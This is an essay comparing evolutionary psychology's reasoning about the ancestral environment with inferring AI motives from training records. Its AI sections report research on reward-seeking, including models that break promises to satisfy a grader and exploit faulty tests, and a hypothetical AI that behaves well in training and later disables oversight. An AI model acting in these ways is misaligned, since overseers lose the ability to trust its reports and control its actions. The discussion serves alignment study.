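# Unknown Ancestral Environments and Fully Logged AI Training Data

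## Inferring what a mind was shaped to do

Evolutionary psychologists study the human mind as a product of natural selection. They ask what disgust, jealousy or parental love are for, and look for the answer in the conditions under which our ancestors lived and reproduced. Nobody recorded those conditions. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also produce systems with something like motives, but they can store every text a model learned from and every reward it received.

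People in both fields practise inference from history, which means inferring a system's aims from the process that shaped it rather than from its present behavior or inner workings. Critics of evolutionary psychology object that too much of the relevant history has been lost. If that were the only difficulty, a complete training record (everything a developer logs while making a model) would remove it for AI.

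"Motive" has a modest meaning here. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, treats a motive for X as a pattern in the system that favors actions it believes will lead to X. Describing a system this way helps predict what it does, but doesn't imply that a separate part inside the system corresponds to the motive.

### Why behavior is not enough

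A system can perform well in training without having learned what its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, and an image classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia but had learned to recognize which hospital took the X-ray. Language models raise the same problem when an automated grader scores their answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that pursues the intended goal and one that pursues the grader's approval behave identically.

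In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive mathematical limits on what an observer can predict in such cases. One of their examples is a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect ordinary patients. Doctors now want to use it for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models of the disease fit everything observable in ordinary patients equally well but give different results for the new ones. In one model, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%; in the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer who has seen every past decision therefore still cannot predict which treatment the AI will choose.

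In that example, the observer knows the AI's goal, which is to get the best result on average. Usually the goal is unknown as well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two helps to infer the third, but an observer who sees only the actions knows just one.

The difference between the rival motives matters mainly because they may not keep producing the same conduct. An AI that wants long-run power has reason to behave well in training and then, once in use, to disable the systems that oversee it. An AI with a bundle of narrow habits, each tuned to some kind of training task, is unlikely to carry out such a novel plan. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on behavioral selection, makes this comparison to explain why the motive behind good behavior matters.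 The system's history is further evidence, and it is easy to get if somebody kept it.

### Selection and adaptation

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, illustrate it with a hypothetical example in which some ancestral humans had neural circuits that made dung smell sweet, and others had circuits that made them avoid it. The dung-eaters fell ill more often, had less energy for finding food and mates, and left fewer children. Children tend to resemble their parents in their circuitry, so the dung-eaters became rarer over the generations and eventually disappeared.

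The danger of disease was a selection pressure, a feature of the environment that makes some heritable variants reproduce more than others. Disgust at dung is an adaptation, a trait that exists because it helped its ancestral bearers reproduce. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* distinguishes being an adaptation, which is a fact about the past, from being adaptive, which is a fact about the present. A craving for fatty food could easily be an adaptation without being adaptive where fast food is readily available.

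Evolutionary psychologists therefore begin with what Cosmides and Tooby call an adaptive problem, one that recurred in the history of the species and whose solution affected reproduction, however slightly. They infer what mental mechanism would have solved it, run experiments to see whether living people have that mechanism, and try to rule out other explanations. The method relies on a picture of the environment of evolutionary adaptedness, the ancestral conditions that selected for the trait. This is a weakness because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has a clear picture of how our ancestors lived, and it is even harder to establish which traits would have helped them reproduce.

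### How training shapes a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a large body of text piece by piece. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the AI researcher, Patel says that one model, Llama 3, was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).

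Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 30%. A procedure called gradient descent calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase or decrease would raise that probability, then shifts each weight slightly in that direction. One such step is called a gradient update, and pretraining is a very long series of them.

Post-training is further training on chosen examples and rewards. A developer might first train the network on well-written answers to customers' questions, then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a task and receives a score, and gradient updates make high-scoring behavior more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases its program passes plus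 a score from a reward model, a second network that judges outputs. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) report in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviors the network had already learned in pretraining.

A number called the seed fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If a developer repeats the run with the same texts but a different seed, the resulting network has different weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

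Højmark and colleagues used checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI model, from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty; the other set reversed the two. On a coding task, each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish the job. Copies of a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when taught that it rewards honesty. Copies of an early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time in the same two conditions. Over the run, the model had become more sensitive to what it was taught the grader rewards. Researchers could not have found this from the reward log alone, because following the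 grader and following the developers earn the same reward whenever grader and developers favor the same behavior.

Forecasters nonetheless reason from training to motives much as Cosmides and Tooby reason from disease to disgust. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* considers what an imagined future model, Agent-3, might come to want as a result of its training. The candidates include high scores themselves, things that correlated with high scores in training, such as knowledge or resources, and goals left over from early training on internet text. Several candidates remain even though the training history is described in advance and in some detail.

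Philosophers make a version of this inference when they derive the function of an inner state from what past selection favored it for. On these theories, if a pattern of brain activity helped ancestral frogs multiply by carrying information about flies, then the same pattern in a living frog has the function of carrying that information. Several philosophers extend this to AI, with training in the place of selection. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) objects that AI systems are artifacts, whose functions depend on what people design, deploy and use them for. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions would then have that function even if its training task was predicting text. This is a reasonable view of what a chatbot is for, but it helps much less in predicting what the chatbot will try to do, because a user's wish for honest answers does not change the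 chatbot's weights.

### Four questions and a formula

Anyone who infers motives from history, human or artificial, has four questions to answer.

1. What happened? For humans this means the foods, diseases, rivals and mates that ancestors met with. For a model it means the texts, rollouts and rewards.
2. How much did each event count? One famine may have changed who reproduced more than a thousand ordinary days did, and a few training examples may have moved the weights more than millions of others.
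3. How did the system respond? Cosmides and Tooby point out that the pile of dung that repels a human attracts a female dung fly, who lays her eggs in it. Training data leave a similar freedom. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain that two networks can do equally well on the same data, compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs.
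4. Could things have gone otherwise? A model that incurs a few penalties for a crude cheat early in training may never try cheating again, even where a subtler version would have paid.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, puts these together in one line:

P(M | H) ∝ P(M) × P(H | M)

M is a candidate motive and H is the system's history. The left side is the probability that the system has the motive, given its history. P(M) is the prior probability that this kind of system has the motive, before anyone looks at the particulars. For a neural network, the prior includes the learner's inductive bias, which is its tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others that fit the data equally well. Strictly, P(H | M) is the probability of finding this history behind a system that has M, but in practice people reason forward and ask how readily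 such a history would have produced M, compared with other histories the system might have had. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the total over all candidate motives gives probabilities that add up to one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the candidate motives for a coding model are "do what the user asked" and "get a high score", with prior odds of 4 to 1 for the first. If every task in the record rewarded and reinforced both motives equally, the odds are still 4 to 1 after a million tasks. If instead some tasks had faulty tests that only a score-seeker would exploit, and this makes the history twenty times as probable for a score-seeker as for a model that does what the user asked, the odds become 1 to 5.

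*Physics of RL* gives a less arbitrary case, using a mathematical toy model of reinforcement learning. In this model, reasoning about reward can become dominant during training even from a very low prior, if the training tasks are varied enough. Plotted against the prior on logarithmic scales, the variety needed is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold cut in the prior multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a real model.

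The essay on behavioral selection uses the same division into priors and selection, and warns against assuming that a model has whichever motive training favored most. Many current models probably don't learn some cheats that reinforcement learning would have rewarded, because they never happened to try them. As a result, their behavior stays closer to what pretraining gave them.

A complete record supplies H, so it directly establishes only what happened. How much each event mattered and how the learner responded are causal questions, which enter through P(M) and P(H | M), and these can't be read from a log. How far the probabilities can spread depends on whether training could have turned out differently. Suppose a hundred runs with the same texts and reward rules but different seeds would produce sixty networks with one motive and forty with another. Someone who knows the texts and rules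 perfectly, but nothing else about the network in hand, should assign the first motive a probability of 60%. Storing the seed identifies which run took place but doesn't show which motive it produced.

### Two differences between evolution and training

The formula fits both cases, but the processes differ. Selection makes some variants in a population of genomes more common and others rarer, and the variants that spread can do so without changing. Gradient descent repeatedly edits one network, with each update starting from the weights the last one left.

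The mathematics makes this gap look smaller. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both processes as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where Δθ is the change in traits or weights (and M is now a matrix, not a motive). The force f is the slope of performance: which way lies improvement, and how steeply. M rescales the step, b covers influences such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection θ is the average of a population's traits and M describes how those traits vary together. In gradient descent θ is a single list of weights. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) likewise describes a standard equation of evolutionary change, due to the biologist Russell Lande, as "literally gradient ascent". How much follows for motives is less clear. Frank presents the law as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis,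 and two processes can obey it while producing very different minds.

The other difference is that evolution shapes genes, which build a learner, whereas training sets the network's weights directly. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation. Death erases what those updates produced, except what culture passes on, and selection then slightly shifts the balance of genes. Developers do not train AI that way, and Pope concludes that evolution is a very bad guide to it. Patel makes a related point to Karpathy, that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, while the weights of a model "are a brain".

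Karpathy agrees about the compression but does not think it settles the comparison. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point for further learning. In his account, pretraining fills the network with knowledge and also builds circuits that let it learn new patterns from the text it is given, which makes pretraining somewhat closer to what genes do. If he is right, a trained model can still learn, and some of its goals could depend on the input it receives after the training record ends.

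## The environment of evolutionary adaptedness

### Bowlby's two uses of the term

Young children everywhere become attached to their mothers, and separation can cause them extreme distress. In *Attachment and loss*, the British psychiatrist John Bowlby (1969) looked for the reason in the conditions under which this attachment evolved, which he named the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" (EEA), coining the term. *Sense and Nonsense* (Laland and Brown, 2002) explains that he regarded attachment as an adaptation that had greatly improved infants' chances of survival in the past, whether or not it still does.

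Bowlby argued that a structure can be called adapted only in relation to a particular outcome and an environment in which it attains that outcome. His example was a small car, which may provide convenient transport in London streets but not necessarily in the Sahara. Engineers design a car around explicit assumptions about where people will drive it, and Bowlby called that setting the car's environment of designed adaptedness. A living thing has no designer, so its structure depends on the environment in which its ancestors lived, which is its environment of evolutionary adaptedness.

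Bowlby thought that the present habitat of most animals is a fairly safe guide to their ancestral one, but that humans have changed their surroundings too fast for this to be true of them. He therefore identified the human EEA with the world our ancestors inhabited for about two million years before farming began. The roughly ten thousand years since then are only 0.5% as long. He inferred what that ancestral world was like from living hunter-gatherers, archaeology and other ground-living primates.

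When Bowlby defined the term, he insisted that each system of a species has its own environment of adaptedness. A cat's heart and blood vessels work within certain ranges of oxygen, pressure and temperature, while a mother's behavior toward her young works within certain ranges of social conditions. But when he applied the term to people, he wrote of one primeval environment, and most of the later dispute is about this use of the term.

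### From a habitat to a statistical composite

Two papers in the 1990 volume of *Ethology and Sociobiology* rejected the idea that the EEA was a single uniform habitat. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) described it as a set of specific features, almost all of which had varied within some range over a species' history. A feature belongs to the set only if the species adapted to it. Two kinds of primate that evolved side by side in the same trees may therefore have different EEAs, because they dealt with different features of those trees or dealt with the same features in different ways.

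So an environment is "novel" in Symons's sense even if only one feature to which the species is adapted now lies outside its historical range. He gives a tentative example from the work of Margie Profet, who argued that pregnancy sickness protects the embryo by turning the mother against foods that smell or taste of toxins. Ethnographers have reported a few cultures without pregnancy sickness, and nearly all of them live mainly on maize. A lack of the vitamin niacin in that diet may stop the mechanism from developing, even though gravity, air temperature and most other conditions have barely changed.

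*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) gives the definition of the EEA that people now usually use. It defines the EEA as "a statistical composite of the adaptation-relevant properties of the ancestral environments" that members of ancestral populations encountered, "weighted by their frequency and fitness-consequences". The EEA in this sense "is not a place or a habitat, or even a time period". Fitness here means the average reproductive success of a design, not the number of offspring one individual happens to have.

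One simple way to write the weighting down is to compare two heritable variants, A and B:

s = Σ pᵢ(Aᵢ − Bᵢ)

Here i indexes the conditions that ancestors met, pᵢ is the proportion of ancestral lives that included condition i, and Aᵢ − Bᵢ is how many more offspring bearers of A left than bearers of B because of it. If the total s is positive, A tends to spread. Suppose a flood strikes one life in a hundred and causes bearers of B to leave two fewer offspring than bearers of A. It adds 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 to the total. A nuisance that occurs in every life but causes them to leave only 0.01 fewer offspring adds 0.01. The rare flood therefore adds twice as much as the constant nuisance. Training examples need a similar weighting.

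Under the formula, a condition in which A and B do equally well adds nothing, so it is not "adaptation-relevant", however common it was. For example, the color of fruit could not have selected among ways of feeding in an ancestor that saw no colors. Tooby and Cosmides say the relevant properties are those that actually interacted with the organism's existing design. So a forest could belong to the EEA of one adaptation but be irrelevant to another in the same animal, and it could become relevant to the second once the animal's eyes had changed.

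### Every adaptation has its own past

Symons assigns an EEA to each species, while Tooby and Cosmides assign one to each adaptation and, strictly speaking, to each change in its design. The EEA of the human language faculty runs from when its first traces appeared until it reached its present structure. The eye's EEA is much older. An adaptation's EEA also includes any later period when selection kept the finished design in place by weeding out departures from it.

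They nonetheless write that, for most purposes, the EEA of a species can be shorthand for the most recent stretch of its evolution in which its present collection of adaptations took shape. They had used "Pleistocene", the geological period that ended about ten thousand years ago, in that sense. They allow for a few exceptions and name one, the ability of adults in herding peoples to digest milk.

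Both 1990 papers reply to work by the anthropologist Paul Turke, who had asked why the last 500 human generations should matter less than the 500 before them. Tooby and Cosmides answer that they don't, but that the proper comparison is with the last 50,000 generations, which they say are a hundred times more important than the last 500 because a complex adaptation depends on many genes, and each needs time to spread. This is plausible for something like the eye. But the figure of a hundred comes from counting every generation equally, while their own definition also weights conditions by their consequences. A short period of strong selection can outweigh a long period of weak selection, especially for a trait that depends on one gene, as their milk example suggests.

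### Why kibbutz children avoided each other

Tooby and Cosmides work through one case in detail, the avoidance of incest. In the 1890s, the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who grow up in close contact lose sexual interest in each other. Tooby and Cosmides first explain why selection would favor this. Close relatives often carry the same harmful recessive gene, which does damage when a child inherits a copy from each parent, and inbreeding may also make offspring more vulnerable to disease.

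They then conclude that our ancestors faced this problem in practice, because harmful genes and infections were common enough to make inbreeding damaging, and the social life of hunter-gatherers made incest a real possibility. An ancestor could not inspect a potential partner's genes, but children who spent their infancy together were usually kin. The adaptation they infer therefore tracks how long two children live in intimate contact during their first several years, and reduces their later attraction accordingly. Symons makes the same point about attraction to youth, arguing that selection can only have built a detector of visible features that reliably went with age, not of age itself.

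In Israel's kibbutzim, or collective settlements, unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small, close groups from early childhood. Tooby and Cosmides report that these children later lacked sexual interest in one another. This was not especially adaptive, because it ruled out suitable partners. On Tooby and Cosmides's account, the mechanism for avoiding incest was working as it always had, but in a setting where its cue, being raised together, no longer indicated kinship. They call such a change in the environment an "environmental mutation". A researcher who tried to explain the avoidance by its present benefits would have to invent some, such as that strangers make better mates because they are easier to deceive.

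The case also shows how little of the past an EEA may contain. What our ancestors hunted does not enter into it. Let p be the proportion of childhood companions who were close kin, c the reproductive cost of mating with one who was, and b the cost of passing over one who was not. Then avoidance pays when

p × c > (1 − p) × b

If nine in ten companions were kin, selection favored avoidance as long as b was less than nine times c. If only three in ten were kin, c had to be more than about 2.3 times b. Someone who finds the mechanism in living people can therefore infer that the proportion of kin and the ratio of c to b together favored avoidance, but not what either value was.

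### Did the definition make the past too uniform?

Tooby and Cosmides report Turke's complaint that people who speak of an EEA treat the past as a "featureless monolith", or as unchanging until people took up farming. Laland and Brown describe a similar objection from the anthropologist Robert Foley and others, that Stone Age people lived in deserts, in forests, by oceans and in the Arctic as well as on the African savannah, so no single habitat can represent them all. Laland and Brown add that calling our ancestors hunter-gatherers does not identify the selection pressures on them, since wasps and rats also hunt and gather. In *An Evolutionary and Chronological Framework for Human Social Behaviour*, Foley uses the chronology of human evolution to investigate how far back particular behaviors go. This approach fits the formal definition of the EEA well, but conflicts with using "Pleistocene"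 as shorthand for everything.

Tooby and Cosmides write that they were surprised to be described as believing in a fairly simple and constant Pleistocene. They say the concept requires only "invariances", statistical regularities that affected fitness and lasted long enough to change a design. An invariance can be as simple as a temperature that never fell below freezing. It can also be a description of variation, such as a mean temperature of 31.2 °C with a standard deviation of 8.1. Their most elaborate illustration is a constant relation between moonlight and danger, both of which vary. In it, kangaroo rats face a 17.6% higher risk from predatory birds under a cloudless full moon than under a new moon, but only in the first sixty days after the winter solstice and only if they range about as adult males do.

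This answers the charge of uniformity, but the argument continued. *EEA = Invariances*, a 2012 essay, responds to a blog post by Greg Laden that again raised the variability of the Pleistocene. The word "composite" is probably part of the problem, because it suggests an average of many habitats, which sounds like one more habitat.

### Two histories with the same average

An invented example shows why an average is not enough. Suppose an animal's coat suits one particular temperature. The animal leaves 4 offspring at that temperature, and 0.01 × d² fewer at a temperature d degrees away. A mutant variety has an adjustable coat that suits whatever temperature it encounters, but it leaves 0.3 fewer offspring because of the machinery this requires.

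In the steady history, every animal lives at 20 °C. In the variable history, half of each generation lives at 10 °C and the other half at 30 °C. A mismatch of a given size has the same effect on reproduction at any temperature, so weighting by consequences leaves both average temperatures at 20 °C. But the average number of offspring is quite different in the two histories.

| | Steady history | Variable history |
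|---|---|---|
| Fixed coat, suited to 20 °C | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Adjustable coat | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Selection favors the fixed coat in the first history and the adjustable one in the second. In general, a coat fixed at the average temperature loses 0.01 times the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), so the adjustable coat does better once the variance exceeds 30, which is a standard deviation of about 5.5 degrees. We could predict the right coat in both histories from a composite that included the standard deviation, as Tooby and Cosmides allow, but not from one that recorded only the mean.

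Even the full distribution of temperatures may not be enough. An animal with an adjustable coat may have to grow it in advance, guided by a cue such as day length. If it leaves 3.7 offspring when the cue is right and none when it is wrong, the adjustable coat beats the fixed one only if the cue is right more than about 81% of the time. The timing of the variation matters too. If half of each generation meets good conditions and half meets bad, a variety that leaves 4 offspring in good conditions and 1 in bad averages 2.5, which beats a rival that always leaves 2.2. But if whole generations alternate between good and bad conditions, the first variety multiplies by 4 × 1 = 4 over two generations and the rival by 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84, so the rival wins. The composite therefore has to describe how reliably cues predicted conditions and whether conditions varied within generations or between them.

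A thesis by Schermbrucker describes how critics of evolutionary psychology cite Richard Potts's work on unstable ancient climates to argue that we should not expect the mind to contain specialized mechanisms tied to the regularities of the Pleistocene. Unstable climates support part of this argument, since enough variation can favor flexibility. But the relevant variation is in the particular problem that a mechanism solves. For example, rainfall could have varied widely for a million years while children who grew up together were still mostly siblings and cousins.

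### Irons's alternative

In 1998 the anthropologist William Irons proposed replacing the EEA with the concept of "adaptively relevant environments". A mechanism's adaptively relevant environment consists of the features it must interact with to bring a reproductive advantage. The definition is not limited to the Pleistocene, and the features may still be present today.

Irons's definition differs little from that of Tooby and Cosmides, who also restrict the EEA to properties relevant to a particular adaptation. But his term is a better guide to research, because it doesn't suggest that all the selection happened in a past environment or that modern life must be foreign to us. Alexander challenges the second assumption in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms*, arguing that the environment that mainly shaped the human psyche was social and has therefore changed less since the Pleistocene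 than people often assume. His claim has to be tested separately for each mechanism, because a modern office may resemble an ancestral band in its rivalries over status but differ entirely in how many of the people there are kin.

### Could anyone calculate it?

Laland and Brown ask how a researcher could compute such a composite. The researcher would have to find the ancestor in which a trait first appeared, then weight that ancestor's environment and every later one. Some human traits, such as maternal care or the capacity to learn, may go back to invertebrates. Laland and Brown say nobody carries out this exercise in practice, and they expect it would yield only vague speculation. John Tooby told them in conversation that researchers don't need to know when a trait began, because selection kept modifying the machinery of behavior up until the Pleistocene. Laland and Brown reply that this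 assumes, among other things, that the traits still varied genetically then and have not been under significant selection since. They consider such assumptions reasonable but highly disputed.

Tooby and Cosmides also propose inferring past conditions from the adaptations themselves. Eyes are evidence that there was light in the EEA, and immune systems are evidence that there was disease. From male sexual jealousy, they infer that female infidelity was part of the human EEA. They acknowledge that this method sounds circular, since the past is also used to discover adaptations. But they argue that each species has hundreds or thousands of adaptations, which carry information about overlapping parts of the past. As with simultaneous equations, one can solve the problem once the reliable inferences outnumber the unknowns.

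The comparison is a good one, but if every adaptation has its own EEA, each new adaptation adds unknowns as well as an equation: when it evolved, which rival variants existed, and how much each condition mattered to it. Overlap helps where several adaptations depended on the same condition, as eyes, skin color and daily rhythms all depended on sunlight. It helps much less with a social condition that shaped only one suspected mechanism. *The role of 'the environment' in cognitive and evolutionary psychology* raises a related problem: specifying exactly what a mental mechanism is for seems to require already having detailed information about the EEA.

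So one could roughly estimate the composite after specifying the trait, the rival variant and the conditions that separated them. For incest avoidance, researchers could use studies of hunter-gatherers to estimate how often childhood companions are kin, and medical records to estimate how much inbreeding harms offspring. "The human EEA" as a whole is a placeholder for whatever did the selecting. It has no single time span or set of rivals, so there is nothing definite to average. Even for one trait, the numbers can be hard to find. For male jealousy, a researcher would need to know how often ancestral women were unfaithful, how many fewer offspring their partners had as a result, and what the less jealous men of the time did instead.

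## What is missing from the record of human evolution

The numbers behind male jealousy are hard to find because nobody recorded them. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin thought the same was true of almost everything about the human mind. His 1998 chapter is called "The evolution of cognition: questions we will never answer". Browne, in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, quotes the opening of an earlier version from 1990, in which Lewontin says that if he meant only to report what is known about the subject, "we could stop at the end of this sentence".

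Lewontin accepted that the brain evolved, but he objected to claims about its evolution that lacked evidence. According to Downes in *Evolution of Mind(s)*, Lewontin required anyone who says that selection built our capacity for language to show that remote ancestors differed in linguistic ability, that the differences were heritable, and that the abler speakers left more offspring because of their ability. To learn what the ability was for, a biologist also has to identify the feature of the environment that made it advantageous, usually by comparing related species or populations.

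### Sickle cells and cheater detection

Biologists have all of this for the gene behind sickle cell anemia. Two copies of the gene cause the disease, while a single copy protects against malaria. The philosopher David Buller explains in Scientific American's *Four Fallacies of Pop Evolutionary Psychology* that researchers established this by comparing the surroundings of populations that have the gene with those of populations that don't. They could do this because some people still carry the gene while others don't, and malaria is still common.

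The best-known experiments in evolutionary psychology use a puzzle with four cards, each showing a person's drink on one side and their age on the other. Participants must say which cards they would turn over to check the rule "if you drink alcohol, you must be over eighteen". The right answer is the cards showing alcohol and an age under eighteen. People do much better on this version than on the same puzzle stated in abstract letters. Cosmides argued that people do well when a rule describes a social exchange, in which someone gives something up to receive a benefit, because natural selection produced a mechanism for detecting cheats.

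Lloyd (1999), in *Evolutionary Psychology: The Burdens of Proof*, accepts that the wording of the rule makes a difference but objects that the experiments did not test the evolutionary claim. Nobody checked whether cheater detection is a single, well-defined biological trait, or whether people who are better at it have more children. She adds that participants respond to perceived costs and benefits, whereas selection acts only on real effects on reproduction. An evolutionary account therefore needs evidence that these perceptions were correlated with reproductive effects among our ancestors, and Cosmides and Tooby offered none.

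It would be hard for researchers to find evidence that people who reasoned well about exchanges raised more children. Fossil skulls show how brain volume varied, but not how well individuals reasoned or how many children they raised. Living people provide little evidence either, because successful selection removes the variation it acts on. Once every healthy person can learn a language, researchers have no healthy people without that ability to compare them with.

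Without that comparison, it is hard to rule out that an ability was a side effect of something else. The biologist George Williams doubted that selection had ever directly favored advanced mental abilities. He suggested that it had favored young children who could understand and remember simple spoken warnings, such as those about a river or a fire, and that higher intelligence was a side effect. Downes points out that Lewontin's standard is just as hard for such proposals to meet. Anyone who claims that language was a by-product of a large brain still has to show that a large brain increased reproduction.

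### Bones, tools and living foragers

Climate is probably the best-documented part of the ancestral environment. Chemical traces in seabed mud and old lake beds let geologists track changes in temperature and rainfall over millions of years. The paleoanthropologist Richard Potts used such records in his work on unstable ancient climates.

The social environment has left far fewer traces. Cut marks on an animal bone are evidence that people butchered it, but we can't tell from them how people divided the meat or whether anyone cheated. Stone tools are evidence of what their makers could do with their hands. But tools may improve because of a change in the brain or because of better teaching, and they could look the same either way.

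Researchers can ask living hunter-gatherers about sharing, marriage and child-rearing, but Buller notes that their ways of life vary considerably, even among groups in the parts of Africa where early humans lived. Researchers can learn from these groups the range of arrangements that foraging allows, but not which arrangements were usual half a million years ago. Living hunter-gatherers are also modern people, as distant in time from the Pleistocene as everyone else alive today.

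### Close relatives that no longer exist

Biologists usually compensate for a poor fossil record by using the comparative method. They take a group of species with a common ancestor and look for a trait that some have and others lack. If the species with the trait all face some demand that the others do not, that demand is a good candidate for the selection pressure behind the trait.

Buller argues that the method fails for the traits that make humans unusual. Our closest living relatives, chimpanzees and bonobos, last shared an ancestor with us about six million years ago, and they have no language. To find out why language evolved, we would want to study species that had some of our higher abilities and see what demands they shared with us. Those species would be the other hominins, which are on our side of the split from chimpanzees and are all extinct. Geneticists have sequenced Neanderthal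 genomes, which helps with the question of heritable variation, but nobody can run reasoning experiments on Neanderthals.

This argument is strong for language but weaker for much else that evolutionary psychologists study, because other animals also avoid incest, fear predators and care for their young, and biologists can compare them. These comparisons may not support a theory centered on the Pleistocene. Lloyd cites evidence that chimpanzees and bonobos engage in something very like social exchange. If they do, the relevant adaptation may have evolved in our common ancestor, in which case the life of Pleistocene hunter-gatherers would explain little about its origin.

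### "The past was much like the present"

Stephen Jay Gould, another prominent critic, charged that claims about the ancestral environment "usually cannot be tested in principle", as quoted in a reply in the New York Review of Books. The anthropologist Edward Hagen gives the fullest answer in *Controversies surrounding evolutionary psychology*, where he says that critics wrongly take the EEA to mean only the ways the past differed from the present. Most of what mattered to reproduction has not changed. Physics and chemistry were the same, and there were rivers, cliffs, predators, pathogens, siblings and more distant kin. Women became pregnant and men did not, which Hagen considers the basis of perhaps three-quarters or more of all research in the field.

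Hagen (2004), in *The Evolutionary Psychology FAQ*, explains how such a fact leads to a prediction. Because females bear the burden of pregnancy, a poor choice of mate harms a female more than a male, so females in many species should be choosier. He reports strong support for this in humans and other animals. He is also confident about some ways the past was different: populations were sparser, most societies were probably built around kinship, and many more children died. Parents who were likely to lose half their children had reason to invest most in the healthiest, and he says studies support this too.

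Tooby and Cosmides (2000) reason in the same way about a baby who cries when left alone in the dark. She cries because her brain evolved where a predator might have eaten her, even though there are no hyenas in the suburbs where she lives. We can find this explanation persuasive without knowing how many hyenas there were.

Hagen also argues that, until neuroscientists can trace the brain's circuits, it is easier to start from the ancestral environment and test the resulting predictions on living people. A cubic millimeter of human cortex contains about 50,000 neurons and 200 million connections, and brain scanners can barely detect whether the whole cubic millimeter has become more or less active. On this view, a mistaken belief about the past does little harm because it leads to a failed prediction.

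The list of certainties is a good reply to the claim that we know nothing about the past, but it is less effective against Buller, who grants that our ancestors had to attract mates but points out that every sexual species has to. Male bowerbirds decorate elaborate structures, hangingflies offer captured prey and sedge warblers sing. To predict what humans would do, we need a more detailed description of the problem than we have. The relevant details also depend on what our ancestors were already like. Stones at the foot of a tree, for example, matter to a thrush, which breaks snail shells on them, but not to a woodpecker.

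Ancestral women certainly became pregnant, but this is not evidence about whether selection built a separate mechanism for jealousy in men, because pregnancy existed either way. Hagen's facts are most useful when a prediction follows from them almost directly, as it does for female choosiness. They are less useful for theories that also depend on a rate, such as how often partners were unfaithful.

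### Design as evidence

Another of Hagen's replies would make much of the missing record unnecessary. Anatomists worked out what the heart and lungs are for by looking at how well their structure suited a task, without knowing which genes build them or how many offspring our ancestors had. Hagen borrows an example from the eighteenth-century theologian William Paley, who described an eel that pushes its head through sand and gravel and has a transparent, horny cover in front of each eye. Paley attributed this kind of fit to God, while Darwin attributed it to natural selection. Random changes to a working body are far more likely to damage it than to improve it, so an intricate and useful structure is very improbable unless selection assembled it. Williams proposed evidence of design as the test for distinguishing adaptations from by-products.

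This argument is sound, and it is why nobody asks for fossil evidence that eyes are for seeing. But it depends on being able to examine the structure. An anatomist can dissect an eel's eye, but a psychologist has only participants' answers to the card puzzle and must infer a mechanism from them. Lloyd warns that the supposed mechanism may not exist as a distinct biological trait, and that its present use may differ from its past use. Hagen's own figures for a cubic millimeter of cortex show how difficult it is to examine the brain's structure. This ignorance concerns living brains, though, which researchers can still study.

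### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

In his 2004 FAQ, Hagen wrote that humans could have evolved during the last ten thousand years, "but not much". Geneticists in David Reich's group at Harvard have now measured how much humans evolved in that time. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analyzed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, including 10,016 with newly reported data, and from 6,438 modern people.

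An allele, or version of a gene, can become more common through migration or chance, so an increase alone is not evidence of selection. The researchers used each person's genetic similarity to everyone else to predict how common an allele should be in that person's population. They then tested whether the prediction improved if they assumed that selection had pushed the allele's frequency steadily in one direction at all times and places.

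The study found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection is above 99%. No earlier study of this kind had found more than 21. A looser threshold, at which about half the candidates should be false alarms, yielded 7,689 places, which implies more than 3,800 real cases. Directional selection still accounts for only about 2% of all the change in allele frequencies, while migration, chance and other processes account for the rest. Earlier studies had reported selection at 38 places outside a dense cluster of immune genes. Twenty of these failed the new test, mostly because those studies had not fully corrected for the mixing of populations.

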